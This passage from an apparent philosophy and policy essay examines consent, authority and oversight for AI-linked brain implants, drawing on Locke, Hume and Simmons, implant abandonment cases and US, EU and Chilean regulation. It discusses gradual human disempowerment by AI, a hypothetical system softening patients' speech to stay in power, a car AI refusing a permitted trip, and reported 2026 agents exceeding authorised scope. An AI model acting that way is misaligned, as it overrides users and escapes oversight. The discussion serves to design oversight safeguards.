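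Repeating a question helps with random errors. If a decoder is right 70 per cent of the time for both answers, and nothing else suggests which answer is more likely, one "yes" gives odds of 7 to 3 that she meant it. If the errors are independent, five in a row give odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. But a decoder that leans towards "yes" will make the same mistake five times, and so may a language model that favours the expected answer. Even the speech implant that was 99 per cent accurate could reverse a sentence by missing the word "not".

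The worst arrangement is for the provider's own software to decode a patient's decision about whether the provider keeps its power. A doctor can reduce the risk of a wrong reading by mixing in questions with known answers, and by asking both "Do you want to stay connected?" and "Do you want to disconnect?" A yes to both suggests that the decoder is unreliable. Another laboratory could also analyse the original recordings with separate software. If the disease is getting worse, the doctor should ask the patient about her wishes while she can still confirm them with her eyes.

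It would be wrong, though, to disregard every answer that comes through an implant, because then nothing some people say about their own bodies would count. When checks leave real doubt about whether a person wants to disconnect, it is better to suspend any power she doesn't need, such as control of her limbs, and leave her able to speak.

### Two companies that stopped

Some people with implants have wanted to stay connected and lost the choice, though philosophers mostly worry about people who want to leave and can't. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant from the American company NeuroVista. Electrodes on her brain recorded its activity, and a handheld unit warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medication or get somewhere safe. She came to regard the implant as part of herself, and it gave her the confidence to do things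 she had been afraid to do.

Then NeuroVista ran out of money, and participants had to give up their devices, Jessica Hamzelou reports in a 2023 article for *MIT Technology Review*. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers and were ready to remortgage their house. She was the last person in the trial to have the implant removed, against her wishes. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert, Ienca and Cook discuss whether such a removal can violate human rights. Marcello Ienca argues that if a device has become part of someone's self, only medical necessity could justify removing it without that person's consent.

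The reasons for removing Leggett's implant don't show that she had agreed to lose it. An implant without a manufacturer has no one to replace its battery or investigate a fault, and a trial is normally temporary. These were also reasons to warn her about the risks and plan for the company's failure before the first operation. A person may even sign a form for the removal and still have the device taken out against her will, if the only alternative is to keep a failing device that nobody will look after.

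Her wish to keep the implant was much better evidence than the approval of someone whose mood the system controls, even though her attachment developed after the implant had changed her life and so might look like an adaptive preference. The implant only gave her information and could not adjust her feelings about it, and other people could see what she was able to do with it.

Users of the Argus II had the opposite problem. The Argus II was a retinal implant made by the Californian company Second Sight for people blinded by an inherited disease. A camera mounted on glasses sent images through a processor to electrodes in the eye, producing patterns of light that helped users make out doorways or the edge of a pavement. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris, describes what happened after the company stopped making the device in 2019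 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. More than 350 people had received an implant from Second Sight. One of them, Ross Doerr, learned of the layoffs when he phoned his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job. Users whose external equipment broke had to look for spare parts, sometimes from one another.

People with the Argus II were free to keep an implant that the company no longer supported, or to have another operation to remove it. Their original consent had no obvious defect, but they had no control over how the relationship ended. The company could leave, and they had no way to make it continue the support they had relied on.

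### What a real power to leave requires

The woman in the test case first needs a way to disconnect that does not go through the system. A button in the provider's app is not enough because the provider can change the app. Patients with the RNS epilepsy implant can stop its stimulation by holding a magnet over it. A linked implant could have a similar switch that cuts off the network and the system's control of her limbs, and she should be able to test it on an ordinary day with her own doctor watching. Regular testing also addresses Harris's example of the cancelled passport, because she would find out if the switch no longer worked.

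A patient should be able to withdraw from part of a system without giving up all of it. She may want to keep the software that lets her walk, but refuse the next update and end the system's power to move her without her intention. If these functions are separate, the provider has no medical reason to make her give up one to end another. Removing the hardware is a further decision, since it involves surgery and she may never want it.

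If the cure depends on the remote system, leaving means being paralysed again. Her legal right to leave may then be of little use in practice, like a worker's right to resign from the only employer in town. The most useful remedy is probably another provider that can operate the same implant. This requires technical specifications that other engineers can use and a design that doesn't lock them out. It would also have helped the Argus II users, who needed somebody to take over when the manufacturer stopped supporting their implants.

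Patients can't count on a bankrupt company to pay for maintaining an implant, transferring it to another provider or removing it, so the money has to be set aside before the operation. They should also know whether a failing company could make them give up the implant, as NeuroVista's participants had to, or they could keep it at their own risk.

A person may be unable to take back some of what she gives the system, such as the influence of her recordings on a trained model. An honest provider would tell her this at the start, in the agreement, next to the clause about leaving.

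## Whether many individual consents give the system authority

Suppose the provider in the test case gives its patients a real way to leave, and a million people validly consent to its emergency control of their limbs. The provider then has power over a million bodies, but it may not have authority over them. The political philosopher A. John Simmons describes the same distinction for governments in *Political Obligation and Authority*. Many people think governments have legitimate authority as well as the power to threaten and coerce.

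### The provider's case

Adults may take risks with their own bodies, such as climbing mountains, boxing, or donating kidneys to strangers. Each of the million patients used this freedom. If one woman's consent made her operation permissible, it is hard to see at which later patient the provider began to do wrong. An official who shut the system down would put her back in a wheelchair to protect her from a risk she had accepted. Some philosophers think consent also changes a person's relations with third parties. If so, outsiders have no right to stop what she has permitted.

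The provider can also point out that a million people have signed agreements with it, while hardly anyone signs one before a government taxes them. Most political philosophers have stopped trying to derive the state's authority from its citizens' actual consent, largely because so few citizens have given it. Even Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, his attack on consent theories of government, calls the people's consent "the best and most sacred of any" foundation where it really exists.

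This is a good argument against the claim that the patients don't know their own minds. But it relies on an inference from what each patient permitted for herself to a power over all the patients together and anyone nearby. Philosophers of political consent have studied that inference for centuries, because a government also acts on everybody at once.

### What Locke's contract requires

In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1690) holds that people are naturally free and equal, and that only their own consent can subject them to political power. When they leave this condition, they agree with one another to form a community, and each thereby accepts that the majority will decide for it. Locke thinks a community that needed unanimity would collapse at once, since illness, business and conflicting interests make it almost impossible to get.

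The million patients haven't done anything like this. Each has an agreement with the provider but not with the other patients. They don't form a body that can make decisions, so a majority can't accept a new kind of emergency control on behalf of the rest, and they can't instruct or replace the provider. Like a bank with a million customers, the provider doesn't gain authority to govern people by having agreements with so many of them.

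Locke says that a person who expressly joins a commonwealth remains its subject permanently, unless the government dissolves or a public act releases him. That would suit the provider, but Locke also says that nobody can transfer more power than he has. People have no arbitrary power over their own lives, he argues, so they can't give it to a ruler. That argument rests on his view of God's law, which not everyone shares, but the limit on what people can transfer doesn't depend on religion. For example, a bus driver has no right to endanger her passengers, so she can't give the provider that right.

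Locke also argues that people who appoint lawmakers authorise them "to make laws, and not to make legislators", so the lawmakers can't pass their power to anyone else. By the same reasoning, the provider would have to ask the patients again before transferring emergency control to a new corporate owner, or to an AI system that writes its own rules for using that control. Locke also wants rulers to govern by settled, published laws. If automatic updates can change the definition of an emergency overnight, the patients are under something closer to what he calls "extemporary" decrees.

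### The sleeping passenger

Most of what a linked system does to a patient happens years after she signed, so the provider may want to treat her continued use of the implant as consent to whatever has changed since. Locke's idea of tacit consent is a precedent. He claims that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to obey its laws while they do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), he seems to stretch the idea too far.

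Hume replies that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving his country. He says we might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left. Hume also thinks staying can express consent only if the person believes the matter depends on his choice.

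The film's first patient, Martin, is almost exactly like this passenger, since Caster's machines joined him to the network while he was close to death. The woman in the test case joined while awake. She is more like the person Hume considers the best example of tacit consent, a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. But the comparison holds only for the terms she knew. If the provider announces new terms after the operation, and she would lose the use of her legs if she refused them, she doesn't accept them by continuing to walk.

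Simmons gives a further reason why staying is not consent. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes his 1976 definition, on which a person consents by giving someone else "a special right to act" where normally only she is free to act. He treats consent as a deliberate act whose understood purpose is to change people's rights. Someone who stays in the town where she was born usually stays for her job or family, not to change anyone's rights, and a patient who walks to the kitchen is going to get breakfast. Joseph Raz's definition, given in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, depends on belief instead of purpose. The person must believe that her behaviour will change what someone else may or must do, and that observers will understand it that way. The patient's walk to the kitchen is not consent on this definition either.

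Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends a more modest version of tacit consent, in which it is reasonable to presume that someone has actually consented unless evidence suggests otherwise. A doctor could reasonably presume that a patient who has used her implant happily for five years still agrees to routine maintenance. The presumption ends if she objects, and the provider rarely needs it, because it can ask her through the same connection it uses to send updates.

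### Owing something for the benefits

A defender of the provider could argue from fairness instead of consent. According to the textbook chapter *Political obligation*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who accept a benefit should give something back, so those who benefit from police, roads and hospitals should obey the law in return. John Rawls developed the idea in the 1960s as a duty of fair play, which applies only if the scheme is just and the person has accepted its benefits.

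To apply this to implants, suppose the provider runs a rescue scheme. Last year the system used the arms of a stranger connected to it to pull the woman out of a river. Now she is standing on the bank while another swimmer drowns, and the provider claims it is her turn to have her arms used, though she never agreed to the scheme that saved her life.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle with an example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Your neighbours find a public address system and assign every adult one day a year to run it. They play records, read the news and tell funny stories, and you sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up the day, even though you enjoyed the programme, because people can't put others in their debt by giving them things they didn't ask for.

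Simmons thinks the example doesn't refute the principle for people who accept benefits rather than merely receive them. His contrasting case, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, is a man who refuses to join a scheme for a public well and then goes out of his way to fetch water from it. That man may well owe his share. *Political Obligation* objects that most of what a state provides, such as peaceful streets and national defence, is "open", meaning that people can hardly avoid enjoying it. The air cleaned by Caster's machines is also open, because people downwind of his laboratory can hardly avoid breathing it.

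The connected woman went to the clinic and asked for her implant, so she accepted a benefit in Simmons's sense. If she owes something for it, a reasonable price or a share of the maintenance costs would be a natural way to repay it. If she was unconscious when she was rescued from the river, she only received the benefit of the rescue, but if she had pressed a button to summon help, she would owe the scheme something.

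Even then, a debt doesn't give the provider the right to collect it by moving her arms. A patient who has received donated blood may have a duty to donate when she is well, but a nurse may not strap her down and take it. The blood example isn't decisive, because governments do enforce some duties of this kind, through taxes and occasionally conscription. But a government that conscripts people can be taken to court or voted out for it. Something more urgent can also override a debt. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) imagines a doctor who has promised to speak at a dinner when an epidemic strikes a nearby town. The doctor still has an obligation to attend the dinner, but he ought to go to the town instead.

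Rawls later concluded that most citizens of a reasonably just society have no general obligation to obey its laws, only a natural duty to support just institutions. The provider can't start from that duty, because doing so would assume that its power over the million patients is just, which is the point in dispute.

### People who never agreed

If the system halts a bus driver who is linked to it, her passengers lurch forward. They didn't consent to this by buying a ticket, since they have probably never heard of the link.

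Requiring consent from everyone the implant might affect would be too strict, because one neighbour could then keep the woman in her wheelchair by refusing. People already impose small risks on strangers every day by driving, lighting barbecues and going to work with a cold. Non-users can't reasonably demand a veto, but they can demand that somebody keeps the risk low and answers for it when things go wrong. The patients' consent doesn't meet either demand, however many of them give it.

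Children whose parents connect them never freely choose to join. Locke says that a father can't bind his children by any agreement, because a grown son is as free as his father was. As guardians of a child's interests, parents may consent to surgery she needs, and a paralysed girl might need the implant at six. But their authority ends when she grows up, so they can't agree to a permanent link. She should be able to leave at eighteen, although by then she will have no adult experience of life without it.

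Locke also describes how parents can limit their children's choices without binding them. A father may leave his son land on the condition that the son joins the father's commonwealth. The son can refuse, but then he loses the land. A connected generation could do something similar without meaning to. If employers, universities and emergency services all come to assume that everyone has an implant, a young person could still legally refuse one, but she couldn't easily find work.

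### Powers that nobody had to give

An implant that links one town councillor to the system gives the provider power over one vote. On a council of thirteen, the provider gains a majority when the seventh member accepts an implant. The seventh operation may be identical to the first, with the same form and the same careful doctor, but the system can decide who runs the town only after the seventh. None of the seven could have consented to this on her own, because none of them controlled the council.

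The provider could point out that groups often create powers their members lack. A thousand investors can found a company that none of them could afford alone, and Locke himself describes a legislature's power as the joint power of everyone in the society. But investors know they are founding a company, whereas the first councillor may have signed when the provider had two hundred patients, none of them in politics. If the provider told every new patient who else was connected and what it could do with all of them together, their consent would cover more, but it still wouldn't cover the townspeople whom the council governs.

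Locke saw that people's strength is more dangerous when one person commands it. He writes that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than someone exposed to that of 100,000 separate men. The total strength is the same in both cases, but the separate men would have to agree before they could use it together.

People can also lose power when others control how they communicate. Hume describes a usurper whose followers may all want him to fall, but who survives because he prevents them from communicating openly and learning what the others intend. A linked system that handles its patients' speech could stay in power in the same way. Half a million people might each want to disconnect and say so, but if their implants soften what they say, each might conclude that nobody else wants to.

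### A hundred accountants

Competition can lead people to make individually sensible choices that produce a bad overall result. Suppose 100 accountants in a city compete for the same clients, and the provider offers them an implant that lets them work faster. Each accountant who gets the implant gains 6 points on a common scale of how well people's lives go. Their implant also lowers the score of each of the other 99 accountants by 0.1 points, because those accountants lose a little business and clients begin to expect answers at midnight.

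If k of the others have adopted, an accountant ends up with

6 − 0.1k if she adopts, and −0.1k if she doesn't.

| Others who have adopted | Her result if she adopts | Her result if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | −3 |
| 60 | 0 | −6 |
| 99 | −3.9 | −9.9 |

Each accountant is 6 better off with the implant whatever the others do, so all 100 adopt. Each then has 6 − 9.9, or −3.9, although each would have had 0 if nobody had adopted. With 60 implants in the city, each owner is still slightly better off than at the beginning, while the other 40 accountants have each lost 6. From the 62nd adopter onwards, everybody is worse off than at the beginning.

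All 100 people in this example could have understood the form and agreed without being threatened, yet they would all have had reason to vote for a ban at the start. People can therefore all buy a product even if they would all prefer that it didn't exist, so a provider's sales figures don't show that it has a mandate.

The provider can also take advantage of this. Since an accountant always gains 6 by adopting, she will accept any terms that take less than 6 from her, whether in money or in reach. If the terms took 5.9, all 100 would still sign and end at −9.8. They will concede just as much however badly off they are, which makes this a likely setting for exploitation.

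The result depends on the numbers, which are invented. If each adoption made every other person worse off by 0.05 instead of 0.1, universal adoption would leave everyone 1.05 better off. The break-even loss is 6/99, or about 0.06. Healing will often impose much less than that on others, since a paralysed woman who walks again takes almost nothing from her neighbours, and a cured patient who no longer spreads an infection benefits them. Enhancement is more likely to exceed the break-even loss when people want an advantage over others, as in an exam or a competition for promotion. Not all enhancements will follow this pattern, since a better memory has value even if everyone has one.

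### Giving up control for comfort

People may also hand over decisions when nobody is competing with them. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that they will because AI makes decisions better and with less effort. He assumes that the AI serves human interests perfectly, so someone who insists on deciding for herself lives worse than she would by following its advice. As more people follow it, they lose the skills they would need to stop.

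His evidence comes from ordinary software. People let algorithms choose their music and films, dating apps are testing automated matchmaking, and in one study he cites, users preferred a chatbot's legal advice to a lawyer's. These examples show that people are willing to delegate, mostly in small matters, but not that they would let a system choose their spouse or their government. In another survey he cites, people were willing to rely on chatbots for advice about traffic law but not about divorce.

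Krook considers the argument that perhaps people should stop driving because machines drive so much better. In insurance data on Waymo's self-driving cars, property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. He replies by imagining a car with a very capable AI whose purpose is to prevent harm. On a rainy Sunday night, it refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party. An implant with emergency control could similarly refuse to walk the woman down an icy path. Either refusal might reduce her risk of injury but would make her miss the party.

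He compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over an adult's money and life choices, as happened to the singer Britney Spears from 2008 to 2021. The comparison shows how much someone can lose to a guardian who is supposed to act in her interests. But a court can impose a conservatorship without the person's agreement and can later end it, whereas people who gradually come to rely on an AI have agreed to every step and may have no court to apply to.

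Krook goes too far in claiming that no reward can compensate for a loss of autonomy. A woman who accepts some automatic steadying so that she can walk may well gain autonomy overall. He also argues that captives are never truly happy, recalling the slaveholders who called their slaves content. Frederick Douglass, whom Krook quotes, gives a more specific reason to doubt them. Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. He could correct the slaveholders' mistake because he had escaped and could speak for himself, but a linked patient can't speak for herself if the system controls her speech.

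### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from individuals to whole societies, arguing that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI rebelling or seizing power. People influence the economy, culture and the state openly by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly because these systems depend on them. Companies depend on workers and customers, governments on taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas on people to spread them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

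If AI does most of this work, the need disappears. A company that keeps humans in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, as in the accountants' city. People who avoid AI find it harder to take part in culture, and some of it may eventually be out of reach without AI, much as the courts are hard to use without a lawyer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but no longer steer anything, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure even food or basic freedoms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a process that involves many agents and has no single event marking the loss. Nobody would therefore ask people to consent to the loss at any point.

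One objection is that people would notice and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from automation would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Their example also supports the objection, since many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the lobbying. But that took a long time, and tobacco companies did not run the research offices that legislatures used.

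Another objection is that institutions restrain one another, so the state could tax AI companies and distribute the proceeds. One reply is that citizens who live on payments from the state would depend on its goodwill, while the state would depend less on theirs because it no longer lived on their taxes. Some countries that live on oil revenue, for example, can ignore their citizens. Norway, however, has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they exist beforehand.

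*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The scenarios do depend heavily on this assumption, because employers have little reason to replace people with machines that do the job worse. The case for gradual disempowerment is best read as an account of how people could lose control if AI became better than them at nearly everything, and it does not estimate how likely this is.

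A linked system could have a similar effect with less capable AI, because it doesn't need to replace anyone. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even dictators are somewhat careful because soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. They expect this protection to weaken as machines take over the work. If the officers have implants that can move their arms, the protection weakens even though the same people are still on duty.

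### Cars and telephones

Defenders of linked systems can reply that people accepted most technologies this way, including the telephone, without a referendum. Cars spread through millions of private purchases, harmed pedestrians who had never bought one, and reshaped cities until life without a car became difficult. Yet few people conclude that carmakers wronged everybody or that driving is illegitimate. If competitive pressure and effects on outsiders were enough reason to condemn a technology, people would have to condemn much of modern life.

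The reply is right that neither feature is enough. But Ford could not steer a million Model Ts after selling them. It influenced its customers through prices and spare parts, while each driver still decided where to go. Because the buyers kept control, their purchases didn't need to give Ford any authority over them.

Some newer products, such as cars and phones whose software the manufacturer can change remotely, are closer to the linked system. A company that could stop every car it had sold would raise some of the same concerns. Linked implants raise further concerns because the provider can act on a person's body, and perhaps on the judgment she would use to object. She can sell a car or stop using a phone, but she can't do the same with an implant she needs to walk.

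How much authority the provider needs therefore depends partly on the design. If the implants run inside the body and change only when their users agree, the provider has little ongoing power to justify, and the million patients are much more like a million drivers. The accountants would still have reason to want a ban, because their losses come from competition and would be the same even if nobody could control the implants from outside.

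## Oversight that does not rest on consent alone

Medical law already treats a patient's consent as necessary but not sufficient. A company in the United States or the European Union must satisfy safety rules before it may sell a brain implant to the woman in the test case, however well informed and eager she is. Legislators and courts have also begun to limit what companies may do with brain data, even when customers have clicked "I agree", though none of these rules was written for a company that can move its customers' limbs.

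### Ethics review of trials

Her implant would start as an experimental device. *Mind the gap* (Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviews required in the United States before researchers may test one on people. The FDA examines the device and the study plan. An institutional review board (IRB), an independent committee of doctors, scientists and lay people, checks that participants will be properly informed and free from pressure, and that the potential benefits outweigh the risks. The board can reject a study even if hundreds of people are willing to join. Once a study is under way, the board reviews it at least once a year.

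US regulations also prohibit consent forms from waiving a participant's legal rights or releasing researchers from liability for negligence. The form must state that she can leave at any time without penalty, so a trial couldn't hold her to a permanent link.

Wilkins and colleagues doubt that the boards are well prepared for brain implants. Trials are so rare that a board often has to learn the subject afresh for each one, and most boards have no cybersecurity expert. Researchers have simulated attacks that flood neurons with activity or stop them from firing, although attacks on wireless implants remain theoretical. A board has to weigh visible benefits such as restored speech against a risk nobody can quantify.

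A review board's authority ends with the study, and Wilkins and colleagues report that what happens to participants afterwards varies widely. Under FDA regulations, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the study's risks. A board could stop a trial because the software might make a participant fall, but it isn't supposed to consider what the provider could do with a million users.

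### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

To sell the implant, the provider would need the FDA's approval. Manufacturers used to need a new application for each significant change to an approved device. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve predetermined change control plans, which list future changes a manufacturer may make without applying again. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts for a plan as the December 2024 version: a description of the changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

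For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a walking decoder on new recordings every six months. The plan would state how accurate the new version must be before release and what could go wrong. In the December 2024 text, the FDA said it would consider plans under which software changes itself automatically, and suggested that manufacturers set boundaries for these changes. It advised manufacturers to list only a few specific changes that they can test. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that some changes still require a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the devices or ask a court to stop their sale.

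The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. A plan for the woman's implant could cover tremor prediction if its approved purpose included steadying her movements, but it couldn't cover adjusting her mood or using her arms to rescue a bystander. A sensible broad consent would set roughly the same limits, but here the manufacturer and the FDA set them together. The FDA recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users that the device has such a plan and to describe the changes made, for instance in a version history, but nobody has to ask users for their consent to an update.

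That is reasonable for many updates, since few patients want to approve every improvement. But a safety review can miss a change that matters to the person using the device. A new decoder that completes movements earlier might pass every accuracy test and still give her less time to stop a movement.

The rules for more capable AI are unsettled. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper suggests scaling scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and autonomy. It also proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and comments close on 19 October. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on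 AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is on the agency's list of guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Neither clinical significance nor autonomy measures how many people one system can reach. An implant that runs entirely inside one patient could score the same on both as a server that controls a million implants.

Products sold to healthy people may get even less scrutiny. The FDA doesn't intend to examine whether low-risk "general wellness" products are medical devices, and Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* (2026) suggests that changes made in January 2026 will let more products qualify. The changes concern non-invasive wearables, so they might cover a wristband that tracks stress but not a brain implant. In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain–Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues want European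 law to treat therapy and enhancement separately and to apply the precautionary principle, which means restricting possible dangers before they are proven. Separate rules would be hard to apply to an implant that can change from a treatment to an enhancement when one setting is adjusted.

### European rules on data and manipulation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company that relies on consent to process health data must get explicit consent. When authorities decide whether someone consented freely, they must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

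This resembles the argument against bundling the cure with the link. If the implant needs recordings from the woman's brain to move her legs, the provider may process them for that purpose. If the implant won't work unless she also lets the provider use them to train an unrelated product, her consent to the training is probably invalid.

But the GDPR governs personal data, not the control of a limb, so a provider could collect only the recordings it needed and still keep emergency control. The provider may not need her consent to process treatment data, because the regulation allows other grounds, including the provision of health care. Withdrawing consent also doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so it doesn't automatically undo what a model has already learned from her data.

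Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A recital, an explanatory passage in the law, warns that brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier. It also says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. Consent can therefore help keep a treatment outside the ban, but it isn't enough on its own. The recital doesn't mention enhancement.

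The Act's ban names subliminal techniques but covers them only when they lead people to harmful decisions. Chiurco, Favaro and colleagues (2026), in *The marriage of neurotechnologies and AI*, rightly point out this limit and partly acknowledge that the ban names such techniques, but they go too far in objecting that the Act doesn't cover subliminal influence. If a linked system calmed nervous supporters of the provider's clinic before a local vote, it would influence them without their noticing, but a regulator might struggle to show significant harm.

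The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their decisions and stop them. An AI-controlled implant would normally be high-risk, because device law already requires an outside body to assess it. The duty isn't yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the person able to stop the system could be a technician at the company rather than the patient.

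### Laws on brain data

In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a politician who had championed the change, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset recorded his brain signals and stored them on Emotiv's servers, and he couldn't export the recordings without a paid licence. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data. The court held that accepting the general terms wasn't enough, because using the recordings for research required his specific consent.

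In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's law taking effect on 1 July 2026. Colorado requires companies to obtain consent before processing sensitive data, while California mainly lets consumers limit how companies use it. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the MIND Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data privacy.

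UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-therapeutic use on children, and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. It isn't binding, but governments without their own law can use it as a starting point.

Some critics think laws on neural data are too broad. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), writing about AI models trained on brain signals, point out that a low-resolution scalp recording may reveal little more than other personal data. Treating all neural data as equally sensitive could delay useful research. For a linked system, these laws are also too narrow, because they mainly protect information that leaves the brain. A provider could encrypt every recording and sell none and still be able to halt a million people.

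### Separation, fresh consent and limits on pooled control

Most of the proposed safeguards limit the provider's power directly instead of asking people to consent to it. One is to design treatments that work without a connection to the provider. This removes much of the provider's leverage, since a patient whose ability to walk has been restored can keep walking without remaining under the provider's control. This safeguard doesn't work for a cure that constantly relies on a remote computer, and a device cut off from the network can't receive an urgent repair remotely.

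A device may need only an occasional connection to be repaired. In 2017, the FDA announced that about 465,000 of Abbott's pacemakers in the United States had a security weakness that could let somebody nearby change their settings. Patients had to visit a clinic to get the fix, a software update that took about three minutes. This was slower than an automatic update, but patients could ask questions first, and a doctor was present if something went wrong.

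Asking for fresh consent stops the provider from treating an old agreement as consent to a new function. This works only if a patient who refuses keeps a working implant. If she declines a new mood adjustment function and the provider stops supporting the old version a month later, she has no real choice. The provider should therefore maintain old versions for a stated period, although each extra version costs money and may contain flaws that later ones have fixed.

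Limiting how many users any one operator can control protects outsiders as well as users. A provider could divide a million users among twenty operators, so that nobody could send a command to more than 50,000 people. That would help against a corrupt employee but not against a fault in software that all twenty operators share. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Releasing updates to a small group first limits the damage from such faults, but when an update fixes a dangerous flaw, the people who receive it last stay exposed for longer.

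Numerical caps also do not cover small groups with a lot of power, such as a linked majority on a town council. A rule for pooled control therefore has to prohibit acts such as coordinating votes or making many people speak in concert, in addition to capping numbers.

### Records outside the system

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope, so stating a limit on a linked system does not prove that the system will obey it. Logs kept outside the system would let someone check whether it stays within its limits. Whenever the system took control of a limb, the implant would send the provider and an independent body a record of the time, the command and the reason.

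A simple method makes later tampering visible. Each record eₙ receives a code hₙ that depends on the record and on the previous code:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

H is a function whose output changes completely if its input changes. If the provider deletes or edits one record, every later code stops matching the independent body's copies.

This protects a record after the implant has written it, but the implant could write a false one. A separate sensor that measures the current at the electrodes would help, since it wouldn't rely on the controlling software's own report. Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that implants may contain components from many suppliers, and that a compromised chip could tamper with how the system runs.

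The records would also be very private, and there could be far too many to read. If a million devices each acted as often as a busy epilepsy implant, they would produce about two billion entries a day. It makes more sense for the independent body to collect a record of every takeover of a limb, but only daily totals of routine stimulation. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but providers may hold these themselves, so the requirement doesn't guarantee that anyone else will have a copy.

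### Disconnection and long-term support

Users should be guaranteed a way to leave if they want to, and continued support if their provider abandons them, as happened to people with NeuroVista and Argus II implants. Someone has to pay for both. US nuclear plant owners must set aside money for decommissioning while their plants are still earning money, and implant makers could similarly pay into a protected fund for every operation.

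Nobody knows what maintaining an AI implant for forty years will cost, so the fund could run short. A large deposit might also keep small companies and universities out, leaving patients with fewer providers to switch to. An insurance pool shared by manufacturers would reduce this problem, although careful companies would help pay for careless ones.

Money cannot guarantee that disconnecting an implant will restore the patient's earlier condition. Wilkins and colleagues note that an inactive implant may shift position or prevent someone from having an MRI scan, while removing it carries the risks of another operation. They also cite ethicists who favour continued support for people who have benefited from a trial implant and feel that it belongs to them. A promise of support is therefore worth having even if every user can switch the implant off.

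### Building duties into the AI

The law requires fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, to act in another person's interests because they have power over that person, who can't easily check what they do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose applying this idea to AI that interprets and acts on brain signals, since a user can't see whether a decoder has read her signals correctly and can't intervene within milliseconds.

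Under one proposal, an AI system that handles brain data would have three duties to its user. Loyalty means putting the user ahead of profit and telling her about conflicts of interest. Care includes testing and monitoring the system and supporting her ability to decide for herself. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with her informed consent.

One AI model would decode the brain signals and propose an action. A second, the "guardian", would check each proposal against written rules and block any action that broke them. Experts would train the guardian by judging its decisions in simulated cases, and it could also learn from how human fiduciaries behave.

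Their example is a paralysed person with a robotic arm. The system detects brain activity that prepares for a reach before the person is aware of wanting to move. Under their rules, the system may use this early signal to become more responsive, but it must wait for the conscious intention before moving the arm. The same rule would give Nancy Smith more chance to hold back when using her piano decoder, but it would delay the notes.

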